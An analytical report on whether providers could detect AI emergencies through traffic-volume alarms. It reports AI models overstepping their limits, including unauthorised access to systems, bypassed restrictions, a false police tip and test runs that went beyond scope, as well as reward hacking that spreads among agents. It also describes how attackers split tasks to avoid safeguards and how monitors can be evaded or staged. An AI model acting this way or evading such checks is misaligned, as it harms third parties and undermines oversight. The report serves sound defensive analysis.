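A provider can complete only as much work as its machines allow, and providers are often close to that limit. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was still "supply constrained". Peters (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 ‘focus’ is ‘practical adoption’*, quotes OpenAI as saying that usage sometimes runs ahead of capacity and sometimes falls behind it.

A service's capacity puts a ceiling on any count of completed requests or tokens. Suppose a service can complete 100,000 requests a minute and normally completes 90,000 on a Tuesday afternoon and 40,000 early on a Sunday. The Sunday count could rise by 150 percent, but the Tuesday count could rise by only 11 percent, however many requests arrived. An alarm set at 50 percent above the baseline could therefore never sound on a Tuesday afternoon. The excess demand would show up as errors and longer queues.

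Counting every attempt that arrives removes the ceiling, but retries then inflate the count. The illustrative figures below assume the same capacity of 100,000 requests a minute, random failures, up to three retries for each failed request, and a sustained overload.

| New requests a minute | Attempts received | Requests completed | Requests abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 | 0 |
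| 102,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 110,000 | 222,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 130,000 | 326,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |

The third row shows how the calculation works. A program abandons a request only after four failures in a row, so if a fraction *f* of attempts fail, the chance of abandoning a request is *f*⁴. The service completes 100,000 of the 110,000 new requests, so *f*⁴ is one eleventh and *f* is about 0.55. The 100,000 successes are therefore about 45 percent of all attempts, which total about 222,000.

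Between the first row and the third, demand rises by 16 percent, completed requests by 5 percent and attempts by 134 percent, so neither count tracks demand closely. Real programs may retry less often. Waiting between attempts helps with a brief overload, but in a long one the delayed retries still arrive. A designer would do better to record attempts, completions, errors and waiting times separately, and to mark repeated attempts where the software allows it.

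New capacity can also create a surge without any new demand. Friar wrote in a September 2026 article that changes to OpenAI's software had increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. If customers were already waiting, a change like that could raise token output by about as much. New chips would have the same effect. Google's rise from 22 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute may therefore partly reflect how quickly it could install machines.

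## Whether an emergency would show in the totals

An emergency might not make total traffic unusually high, so a provider could miss it even with a good baseline. Large services handle so much ordinary work that a dangerous group of agents could account for only a tiny share of the traffic.

### The case for the trigger

The argument for a volume trigger is strongest when agents can start other agents. Suppose a fault makes an agent launch a copy of itself every five minutes, and every copy does the same. After an hour, there are 4,096 agents. The people on duty may spend most of that hour finding out whose agents these are and what they are doing. A counter can raise the alarm before they know, because every step the agents take adds to the provider's request count.

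The count is also hard to manipulate. An agent may write text that misleads a person or a monitoring program, but it can lower its request count only by making fewer requests. A trigger based on the count could also respond to unforeseen dangers, whereas classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless) may miss kinds of misuse their makers didn't expect. The trigger would need little new equipment because providers already collect the counts.

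Agents can also raise activity without growing in number, by calling one another in a loop or competing for the same resource. In the electricity market that Reid and colleagues describe, one price change sends many shopping agents to the same retailer. If a million agents reacted within a minute and each used 10,000 tokens, they would use 10 billion in total. Rijo reported that Google's API was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October, so traffic on a service of that size would rise by almost a third for that minute. If the agents spread the same work over an hour, traffic would rise by only 0.5 percent.

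Those examples are invented. The real incidents described below involved far less activity.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

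Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates in its shorter summary that each intrusion needed perhaps four to six important human decisions.

At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second. The summary originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. The correction matters for a volume trigger. If each request used 10,000 tokens, 2,000 requests a second would have used 1.2 billion tokens a minute, or 17 percent of the 7 billion that Google's API was handling in October 2025. Five requests a second would have used 3 million tokens a minute, which is 0.04 percent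 of Google's traffic at the time and about 0.01 percent of the traffic on a service handling 32 billion tokens a minute.

Google's API is only a comparison here, because the hackers used Anthropic's service, which may have been considerably smaller. The assumed 10,000 tokens per request may also be too low. If each request used 68,000 tokens, the median input in the Copilot records, the campaign would have made up 0.3 percent of Google's traffic in October 2025, still much less than the ordinary difference between a weekday afternoon and a Sunday night. At 10,000 tokens per request, more than a thousand such campaigns would have to run at once to trigger an alarm set 10 percent above the baseline of a 32-billion-token service.

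Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually led it to detect the hackers. That could mean long hours of activity on the same accounts, repeated warnings from classifiers or something else. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

Counts did help in the investigation. Anthropic used the volume and pace of requests to establish that the AI was doing most of the work, and it took the large gap between how much data Claude read and how much text it wrote as a further sign that Claude was analysing stolen information. This supports using activity data, because the content was misleading. The hackers had divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately, and had told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. But Anthropic was already examining suspicious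 accounts by then, and its description of the case does not mention a rise in total traffic.

### How many agents it takes to move the total

A 10 percent rise on a service handling 32 billion tokens a minute is 3.2 billion tokens a minute. If each agent uses 50,000 tokens a minute, that rise would take 64,000 agents working at the same time.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed pace. In the median turn, a Copilot agent makes a little over four requests a minute. If each request reads 68,000 tokens, the agent uses about 290,000 tokens a minute, and 11,000 agents would be enough. Most of those tokens would come from the cache, and excluding them would lower both the agents' token count and the service's total.

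Anthropic has run a large group of agents for a legitimate purpose. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of DNA data that Claude carried out with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the search used about 950 agents. At 50,000 tokens a minute each, they would have used 47.5 million tokens a minute, about 0.15 percent of the traffic on a service that handles 32 billion tokens a minute.

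The table compares these cases on a service of that size and on a much smaller one. All the token figures depend on the assumptions above.

| Event | Tokens a minute | Share of a 32-billion-token service | Share of a 1-billion-token service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign at its peak | 3 million | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Enzyme search | 47.5 million | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| 64,000 agents | 3.2 billion | 10% | 320% |
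| A million shopping agents in one minute | 10 billion | 31% | 1,000% |

The harmless search is about 16 times as large as the espionage campaign. This ratio is rough because the search estimate depends on a guess about tokens per agent, and the campaign estimate on a guess about tokens per request. But the campaign would be larger only if each research agent used fewer than about 3,200 tokens a minute or the hackers' requests were about 16 times as long as assumed. So an alarm based on the total and sensitive enough to catch the hackers would also have gone off for the biologists.

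Extra agents would be easier to notice at a small provider. On the 1-billion-token service, 2,000 agents would raise traffic by 10 percent. But a small service, like a large one at night, probably has more erratic traffic, so the limit would have to be higher.

The figures also weaken the case for using total traffic to detect multiplying agents. If one agent starts the process and the number doubles every five minutes, there are 100 agents after 33 minutes and 64,000 after 80. After 96 minutes there are 640,000, and they use as many tokens as all the service's ordinary customers together. An alarm set at 10 percent of that level would give no warning for the first 80 minutes. It would then go off about a quarter of an hour before the agents matched the customers' use, which is useful if the response is automatic.

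Other limits would probably stop the agents sooner. Providers limit how many requests a customer can make, and someone has to pay for the usage. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, 64,000 agents would cost $3,200 a minute. Runaway agents on a single account should hit a rate limit or a spending cap long before they noticeably raised the total. To raise it, they would have to spread over many accounts or start somewhere with very generous limits, such as a provider's own research systems.

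### Harm from a handful of requests

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in the police form as though it might have information about the case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

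The police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them. Detecting and reporting it had taken 81 days. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that Philadelphia police complained that the company had not informed them for months. A volume trigger could not have shortened the delay, because submitting a form takes very few requests and the model was supposed to be visiting websites anyway.

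Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the form among several kinds of misbehaviour. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world effects, so pausing a whole service over any of them would have been far out of proportion.

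Some low-volume incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents among 481 million transcripts would not have noticeably changed any total.

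The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience when it ran a test 43 times with Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

People can also misuse a powerful model without generating much traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets a program use the models, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block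 dangerous biology. Anthropic closed it after an outsider's tip in April 2026. The contractors took no model weights or customer data, but a person seeking help with a biological weapon might need only a few conversations.

The damage in such cases depends on what the agent can access and what its user wants, so the amount of activity is a weak basis for a trigger.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

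A group of agents may also start to behave badly without growing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests demanded a wrong answer. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

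Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which the software marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat (34 percent) still cheated.

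Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and placed a single persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. When the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

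The paper reports no totals for tokens or tool calls, so whether activity changed is unknown. The design also left little room for a surge. The number of agents in a network stayed the same, and each could make at most 20 tool calls. With 191 agents not under Vaid's control, a network could make no more than 3,820 tool calls in a round, however many agents cheated. Activity might have fallen as cheating spread, because an agent that copies a cheat can stop once the test passes, while an honest one may keep trying to fix code that is already correct.

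The experiments do not show that misconduct would spread among real companies' agents. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But the experiments are fairly strong evidence that the conduct of a group of agents can change a great deal while the number of agents stays constant. A volume trigger that counts sessions would not detect such a change.

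### Loud, quiet and invisible emergencies

Emergencies differ in their effect on a provider's counts. A loud emergency pushes the total outside its ordinary range. A quiet one appears in the provider's records but barely changes the total. An invisible one leaves no requests in those records.

| Emergency | Visibility | Effect on the provider's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents multiplying across many accounts | Loud, but only once there are tens of thousands on a large service | Sessions, requests and tokens rise together |
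| A crowd of agents reacting to one signal | Loud for a minute or so | An hourly average may hide the rise |
| Hacking by a small group of agents | Quiet | A tiny share of requests |
| One harmful payment, message or command | Quiet | One or a few tool calls |
| Misconduct spreading among existing agents | Probably quiet | The number of agents may not change |
| Agents running on someone's own machines | Invisible | None, or a fall if the work has moved there |

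The same event can be obvious in one provider's totals and hard to see in another's. If 64,000 agents divide their work equally among four services that each handle 32 billion tokens a minute, each service's traffic rises by 2.5 percent. A provider's count could also fall as an emergency gets worse, because an agent that gets hold of a model's weights and runs them on other machines no longer needs the provider's service.

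An automatic pause may be needed only for emergencies that grow too fast for people to investigate. Quiet emergencies may leave time for that, as the espionage campaign did, so a trigger that misses them could still serve this narrow purpose. But it could also miss fast emergencies that involve little traffic. An agent with access to a bank's payment system or a company's main database could do severe damage in seconds with a few tool calls.

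### Counts per account, tool or target

An event that barely changes the overall total can stand out in a narrower count, because the same activity makes up a larger share of it. The espionage hackers made five requests a second, about as many as 70 Copilot agents working continuously, which would look extraordinary on one person's account.

The hackers' traffic might look normal on a business account. About three people at OpenAI kept roughly 100 coding agents running for a month, and together the agents averaged nearly three requests a second, similar to the hackers' peak. Comparing an account's traffic with its own history would help, but not for new accounts. Hackers can also split 300 requests a minute across 50 accounts, so that each makes six a minute, close to the pace of one busy coding agent. Anthropic banned more than one account in the espionage case, and the organisers of campaigns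 to copy Claude's abilities also spread their requests over many accounts.

Counts by tool would be more informative in some cases. The hackers relied mostly on standard security-testing programs, and a sudden run of calls to these from an account that had only ever edited web pages would be a good reason to look closer. But genuine security firms use the same programs all day, which is presumably why the hackers posed as one. A count by tool would not have helped with the false police tip, because Claude's job was to carry out tasks on web pages and one more completed form would have looked routine. A rule forbidding it to submit forms on real websites would have dealt with the problem directly.

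Counting works much better where the expected number is zero. The models in Anthropic's four security incidents should have had no connection to the internet, so a counter on the network could have raised the alarm at the first outside connection. It would have to count actual connections rather than signs of internet access in transcripts, such as web addresses. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for such signs, the first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then had to review. A counter could also cover the contractors' API key, since a key that belongs to no approved project should have no traffic. An alarm for outside connections would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which expected its test to use the internet.

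Counting agent activity by target works best for attacks that concentrate on one organisation. Suppose 10,000 agents try to log in to the same bank within a minute. If each uses 50,000 tokens, they add 1.6 percent to a service's total of 32 billion, which nobody would notice. But if the bank normally gets 200 visits a minute from agents, the attack brings 50 times that number. As with withdrawals, the bank has the better count, because the AI provider would have to extract the bank's name from the content of the tool calls. The espionage campaign would have been harder to spot this way, because its peak, divided evenly among 30 targets, was ten model requests a minute for each, although one request can start a program that contacts the target many times.

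The total could be a better signal than any of these for one kind of emergency. Suppose a malicious instruction passes from one company's agents to another's through emails or shared files, and each affected customer then runs one extra agent. No account looks unusual, and the agents may use different tools on different targets. Once 64,000 customers are affected, the total on the large service is up by 10 percent. But it would rise by the same amount if 64,000 customers tried a new feature that gave each one an extra agent.

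## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

After choosing a count and building a baseline for it, a designer needs a rule for when a reading is high enough to pause the service. A lower threshold catches emergencies sooner but produces more false alarms. Because emergencies are rare, even a rate of one false alarm a year could produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Three alarm rules

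The simplest rule is a fixed limit. The service pauses when the count passes a set number, such as 130,000 requests a minute, regardless of the time of day.

A limit set in standard deviations above the expected level of traffic moves with that level. The standard deviation measures how far actual traffic typically differs from what is expected. If a provider expects 100,000 requests this minute and the standard deviation is 5,000, a limit of three standard deviations is 115,000 requests.

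A cumulative sum adds up small excesses over many minutes:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the excess over the baseline in minute t, in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance subtracted every minute. The alarm goes off when S passes a limit, h. In ordinary traffic, x averages zero, so the allowance keeps bringing S back to zero. S climbs during a lasting rise larger than k. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the rise the designer wants to catch quickly. Its example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 to catch a rise of one standard deviation.

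The invented series below shows traffic, in thousands of requests, over twelve minutes of a weekday morning. Expected traffic grows by 2 a minute, and the standard deviation is 5. A harmless burst arrives in minute 3, and an emergency starts in minute 7, raising traffic by 7 to 10.

| Minute | Expected | Actual | x | S | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | −0.4 | 0 | |
| 2 | 102 | 105 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
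| 3 | 104 | 120 | 3.2 | 2.8 | Three standard deviations (false) |
| 4 | 106 | 104 | −0.4 | 1.9 | |
| 5 | 108 | 105 | −0.6 | 0.8 | |
| 6 | 110 | 108 | −0.4 | 0 | |
| 7 | 112 | 119 | 1.4 | 0.9 | |
| 8 | 114 | 124 | 2.0 | 2.4 | |
| 9 | 116 | 123 | 1.4 | 3.3 | |
| 10 | 118 | 128 | 2.0 | 4.8 | |
| 11 | 120 | 127 | 1.4 | 5.7 | Cumulative sum |
| 12 | 122 | 132 | 2.0 | 7.2 | Cumulative sum, fixed limit of 130 |

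The three-standard-deviation limit gives a false alarm in minute 3 and then misses the emergency. The cumulative sum gives no alarm during the burst and goes off in the fifth minute of the emergency. The fixed limit goes off a minute later, but only by coincidence. Expected traffic passes 130 in minute 17, so this limit would go off every weekday morning even without an emergency.

The standard-deviation limit would detect a sudden jump sooner than the cumulative sum. If traffic had risen by five standard deviations in minute 7, it would have crossed that limit at once. The cumulative sum would have reached only 4.5 and needed another minute to cross its threshold.

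Twelve readings are too few to measure how often each rule gives false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm, assuming independent readings that follow a bell curve and alarms for falls as well as rises. When nothing has changed, a three-standard-deviation limit gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average, and the cumulative sum every 465. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the limit takes an average of 44 readings to trigger an alarm and the cumulative sum takes 10. After a shift of three standard deviations, the limit takes 2.0 readings and the cumulative sum takes 2.6. Engineers often run both rules to catch small and large shifts quickly.

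Theory supports this division of labour. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain that, for a given rate of false alarms, a limit on single readings has the best chance of catching a change the moment it happens. A slightly modified cumulative sum has the shortest average delay in the worst case. That result assumes that readings are independent and that their behaviour before and after the change is known exactly. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls these assumptions "extremely oversimplified" for practical use. A provider may know its ordinary traffic well, but it can only guess what traffic would look like in an emergency.

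The cumulative sum is also very sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the baseline is set half a standard deviation too low, ordinary traffic looks like a small surge, and the textbook settings give a false alarm after 38 readings on average. With a standard deviation of 5 percent, the 6 percent error in a four-week average of Google's API traffic would set off the alarm about every eight minutes.

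### Why most alarms would be false

At one reading a minute, both rules at their textbook settings would pause the service more than once a day, even if they ignored falls in traffic. An alarm set 10 percent above the baseline would be far worse. If traffic followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent, it would be above that level for about 12,000 minutes a year.

Suppose a designer cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 10,000 per check. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the trigger still gives about 53 false alarms a year. Suppose also that a real emergency happens once a decade and that the trigger has a 50 percent chance of catching it. Real alarms then average 0.05 a year:

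share of alarms that are real = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 52.56) ≈ 0.001

Only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. Catching every emergency would improve this to about 1 in 500, because the number of false alarms would stay the same. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system would have to catch every emergency and also produce only 0.05 false alarms a year, which means a chance of about 1 in 10 million that any one check raises a false alarm.

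| Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005 | 90% |

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70 percent of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58 percent of its alarms would still be real, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Intruders produce 1 record in 50,000 in Axelsson's network, but if an emergency happened once a decade, only 1 minute in 5.3 million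 would be the start of one.

Detectors for AI agents raise many false alarms even when the events they look for are much more common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that search records of tool calls for agents that an attacker has redirected. One detector would rank a random hijacked session above a random innocent one about 88 percent of the time, but if 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, it would still raise 12 false alerts for every true one. Including more or fewer innocent sessions that resembled attacks, with nothing else changed, shifted the share of alerts that were true within a range of 4 to 12 percent. For a volume trigger, that share would probably depend just as much on how many product launches and other harmless surges the test period contained.

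Test results can hide the false alarm problem when most of the test runs are failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector whose flags were right at least 97 percent of the time, on test data in which 87 percent of the runs had failed. At a setting that catches 63 percent of failures and flags 10 percent of successful runs, a quarter of the flags would be right if 5 percent of runs failed, and only 6 percent would be right if 1 percent of runs failed. Anyone judging a proposed trigger should therefore ask how many false alarms it gives in a year of ordinary traffic, and ignore any figure for its accuracy.

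An alarm that is right half the time may not be good enough. Axelsson cites studies of plant control rooms which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false, although nobody had then tested this in computer security. An automatic pause doesn't depend on an operator trusting the alarm, but the company would probably switch the trigger off after a few wrongful pauses.

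Stricter limits also take longer to trigger. The estimates below allow one false alarm in 10 million minutes, or about one in 19 years. They assume a standard deviation of 5 percent and independent readings that follow a bell curve, and they ignore falls in traffic.

| Lasting rise in traffic | Average delay, limit of 5.2 standard deviations | Average delay, cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 14.3 |
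|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 days | 29 minutes |
| 10% | 1 day | 10 minutes |
| 30% | just over 1 minute | 3 minutes |

The cumulative sum works well because its detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, adds about 14 minutes to the time it takes to detect a 5 percent rise.

Counting each account or tool separately makes the base-rate problem worse, because each count adds another chance of a false alarm. A provider that checks 1,000 independent counts every minute, each with a false-alarm chance of 1 in 10 million, is back to 53 false alarms a year. A surge on one account could reasonably justify restricting that account, but it would be poor grounds for pausing the whole service.

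### Why real traffic breaks the calculation

The delays in the table assume that each minute's reading is independent of the one before, which is not true of real traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.12 billion requests to a platform hosting thousands of models. Most models received their requests in bursts, and for many of them busy periods tended to follow busy periods. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) attributes dependence between readings to disturbances that last longer than the gap between readings and so affect several in a row.

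For a limit on single readings, this correlation mainly makes false alarms bunch together. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's calls one by one. If it flagged 5 percent of calls independently, about 69 percent of episodes would contain a flag. The actual figure was 59 percent, because several flags often fell in the same episode. Bunching makes alarms fewer and longer, but a yearly average can then hide a week with ten pauses. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) instead limits the chance of a false alarm in any given window of time, because a cluster of false alarms could overwhelm people such as hospital staff.

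Correlation affects the cumulative sum more severely, because the sum adds up the runs that correlated traffic produces. *Performance of Conventional X-bar Chart for Autocorrelated Data Using Smaller Sample Sizes* (Prajapati, 2013) traces this finding to work published in 1961. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring minutes is 0.5 and halves with each further minute. By a rough calculation, a cumulative sum set to give one false alarm in 19 years would then give about one a day. Roughly tripling h would restore the intended rate, but catching a 5 percent rise would then take about 80 minutes instead of 29.

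An engineer can reduce the correlation by forecasting each minute from the minutes before it and applying the alarm rule to the forecast errors. But Larsen and colleagues explain that the forecast soon adapts to a surge, so the first high reading stands out and the next ones look almost normal. They propose testing a moving window of forecast errors for the pattern that a lasting shift leaves. In simulations, their method detected shifts about as well as the cumulative sum and was better at identifying when the shift began, which would help people investigating an alarm.

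Extreme surges are also more common than a bell curve implies. The curve works well when many customers act independently, because their ups and downs largely cancel out, but customers often act together. Nixon and colleagues describe a popular model for which many users became active in the same part of a month, possibly because related accounts belonged to one coordinated application. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests from another platform and found that the busiest 5 percent of seconds in an hour carried about 9.5 to 18 percent of that hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the hour. These figures are per second and for groups of models, so a provider's total per minute would be smoother.

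The size of ordinary variation changes too. In the same data, jumps from one second to the next were largest late at night. *ServeGen* (2025) found that role-playing traffic stayed steady for a whole day while general-purpose traffic was bursty, probably because programs submit requests in batches. A provider therefore needs to estimate the standard deviation separately for each hour of the day and each product, and keep the estimates up to date.

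Even a modest departure from the bell curve can make a limit meant for very rare events far too low. On a bell curve, a reading exceeds the baseline by 5.2 standard deviations once in 10 million minutes. If traffic instead follows a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and the standard deviation is the same, readings exceed that limit about once in 1,100 minutes, or 480 times a year. Restoring the rate of 1 in 10 million would mean raising the limit to about 52 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 5 percent, the alarm would then not go off until traffic reached 3.6 times its expected level. Real traffic may have thinner tails than this, but the provider would need to show that with evidence.

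### Calibrating without past emergencies

No provider has enough history to show that its false alarm rate is as low as one in ten million minutes, or about 0.05 a year. Ten million minutes is 19 years, and today's kind of AI service is only a few years old. A common statistical rule is that an event that has not happened in a given period probably has a true rate below three per period. A provider that goes a full year without a false alarm can therefore conclude only that its rate is probably below three a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 a year would take 60 years without a false alarm, with traffic that behaved the same way throughout.

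The base rate of emergencies is just as uncertain, and traffic data cannot settle it. By the same rule, three years without an emergency are consistent with a rate as high as one a year. If the false-alarm chance is 1 in 10 million per check and the trigger catches half of all emergencies, then about 90 percent of alarms would be real with one emergency a year, but only 9 percent with one a century.

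Engineers can still test part of the system by adding a simulated surge to recorded traffic, such as a number of agents that doubles every five minutes, and measuring how quickly the alarm goes off. They can also run the rule on live traffic without connecting it to a pause. If the rule gives 53 false alarms a year, they would probably notice within a month. Engineers can use these tests to rule out a bad trigger, but not to establish that a trigger will work in an emergency nobody has thought to simulate.

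The alarm will also need recalibrating whenever agents change. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor that raises alarms about agents that operate computers. The monitor's false-alarm rate tripled when researchers applied it to agents with a more advanced planning model. If half of a volume trigger's alarms were real, tripling its false alarms would reduce that share to about one in four.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle. For an automatic pause, the equivalent is a limit on wrongful pauses, set according to the harm each one does. People can discuss a specific limit, such as one a decade, and then ask how large a surge must be for a trigger within that limit to catch it.

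### Waiting for confirmation

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring traffic to stay above the limit for several minutes. The size of the reduction depends almost entirely on how likely one minute above the limit is to be followed by another. The illustrative table starts with a limit that ordinary traffic exceeds in 1 minute in 10,000, and each column assumes a different value for that likelihood.

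| Minutes in a row required | False alarms a year, independent minutes | 50% chance of another | 90% chance of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 26 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | almost none | 0.05 | 2 |
| 45 | almost none | almost none | 0.05 |

If minutes were independent, requiring a second high minute in a row would solve the false-alarm problem. But if each high minute has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, the trigger needs ten in a row to reach 0.05 false alarms a year, and if the chance is 90 percent, it needs 45. Agents that double every five minutes would multiply about 3.5 times in the nine extra minutes of the ten-minute rule, and more than 400 times in the 44 extra minutes of the 45-minute rule. A million shopping agents that all react within one minute would finish before either rule triggered a pause.

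*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also proposes waiting before responding, because acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers. But multiplying agents may not give a security team another chance to respond, as a hacker who tries again the next day does.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to warnings about unreliable services, judges an alert by the share of alerts that are real, the share of serious events caught, the time to detection, and how long the alert continues after the problem ends. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says engineers cannot perfect all of these at once and recommends combining several time windows. A volume trigger could likewise react within a minute to a very large surge but require half an hour of evidence for a small one. A long window can also prolong the pause, because its average can stay high after the surge has passed.

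### Adding an independent signal

A second signal can cut false alarms with less delay. Suppose it appears by chance in 1 ordinary minute in 1,000 and in 80 percent of the emergencies that the volume count catches. If the service pauses only when both signals are present, false alarms fall from 53 a year to about 0.05. The trigger then catches 40 percent of emergencies instead of 50, and about 43 percent of alarms are real. The pause has to wait for the slower signal, so a second signal that takes ten minutes to collect delays the pause by at least ten minutes.

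This works only if the signals give false alarms for different reasons. If product launches that set off the volume alarm also set off the other signal 20 percent of the time, the trigger still gives more than ten false alarms a year, and only about 1 alarm in 260 is real. Requests and tokens would be a bad pair, since the Copilot records show them rising and falling together. Pairing traffic volume with a bank's own record of unusual withdrawals would be much better, at least for attacks on that bank. Independent signals also help guard against deliberate interference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for monitors that do not fail when the agents fail, which is a reason not to rely on activity reports written by the agents.

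### Avoiding the alarm and setting it off

All of these calculations assume that nobody is trying to influence the trigger. Someone who knows the limit can stay below it. A cumulative sum makes this harder because small excesses add up, but it still tolerates excess activity up to k. Axelsson also warns that an attacker may be able to train a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

Someone, such as a competitor or an extortionist, might also deliberately stage a surge to force a halt, without any dangerous use of AI. Lowering the rate of random false alarms doesn't prevent this. If the threshold is set so that half of alarms would otherwise be real, one staged surge a year would leave only about 1 in 22 real. Staged alarms could also make a later attack easier, because a company that has suffered several pointless halts will be tempted to raise the limit or switch the trigger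 off. Requiring longer confirmation makes a surge more expensive to stage, and requiring evidence from another organisation makes it harder still.

Researchers seldom test detectors against opponents who adapt. Only one of the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues examined did so. A provider should therefore not assume that a false-alarm rate measured on past traffic will hold once the trigger can stop a service.

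Tomašev and colleagues want trigger conditions to be hidden and changeable so that they are harder to avoid. US stock exchanges publish theirs, but pushing the S&P 500 down 7 percent would take an enormous amount of selling, while anyone with enough accounts can send requests. Secrecy protects less well against staged surges, because someone who wants a halt can keep adding traffic until one happens. It also becomes less effective over time, since each pause reveals something about the limit. Employees, or agents working inside the company, may also be able to read the settings.

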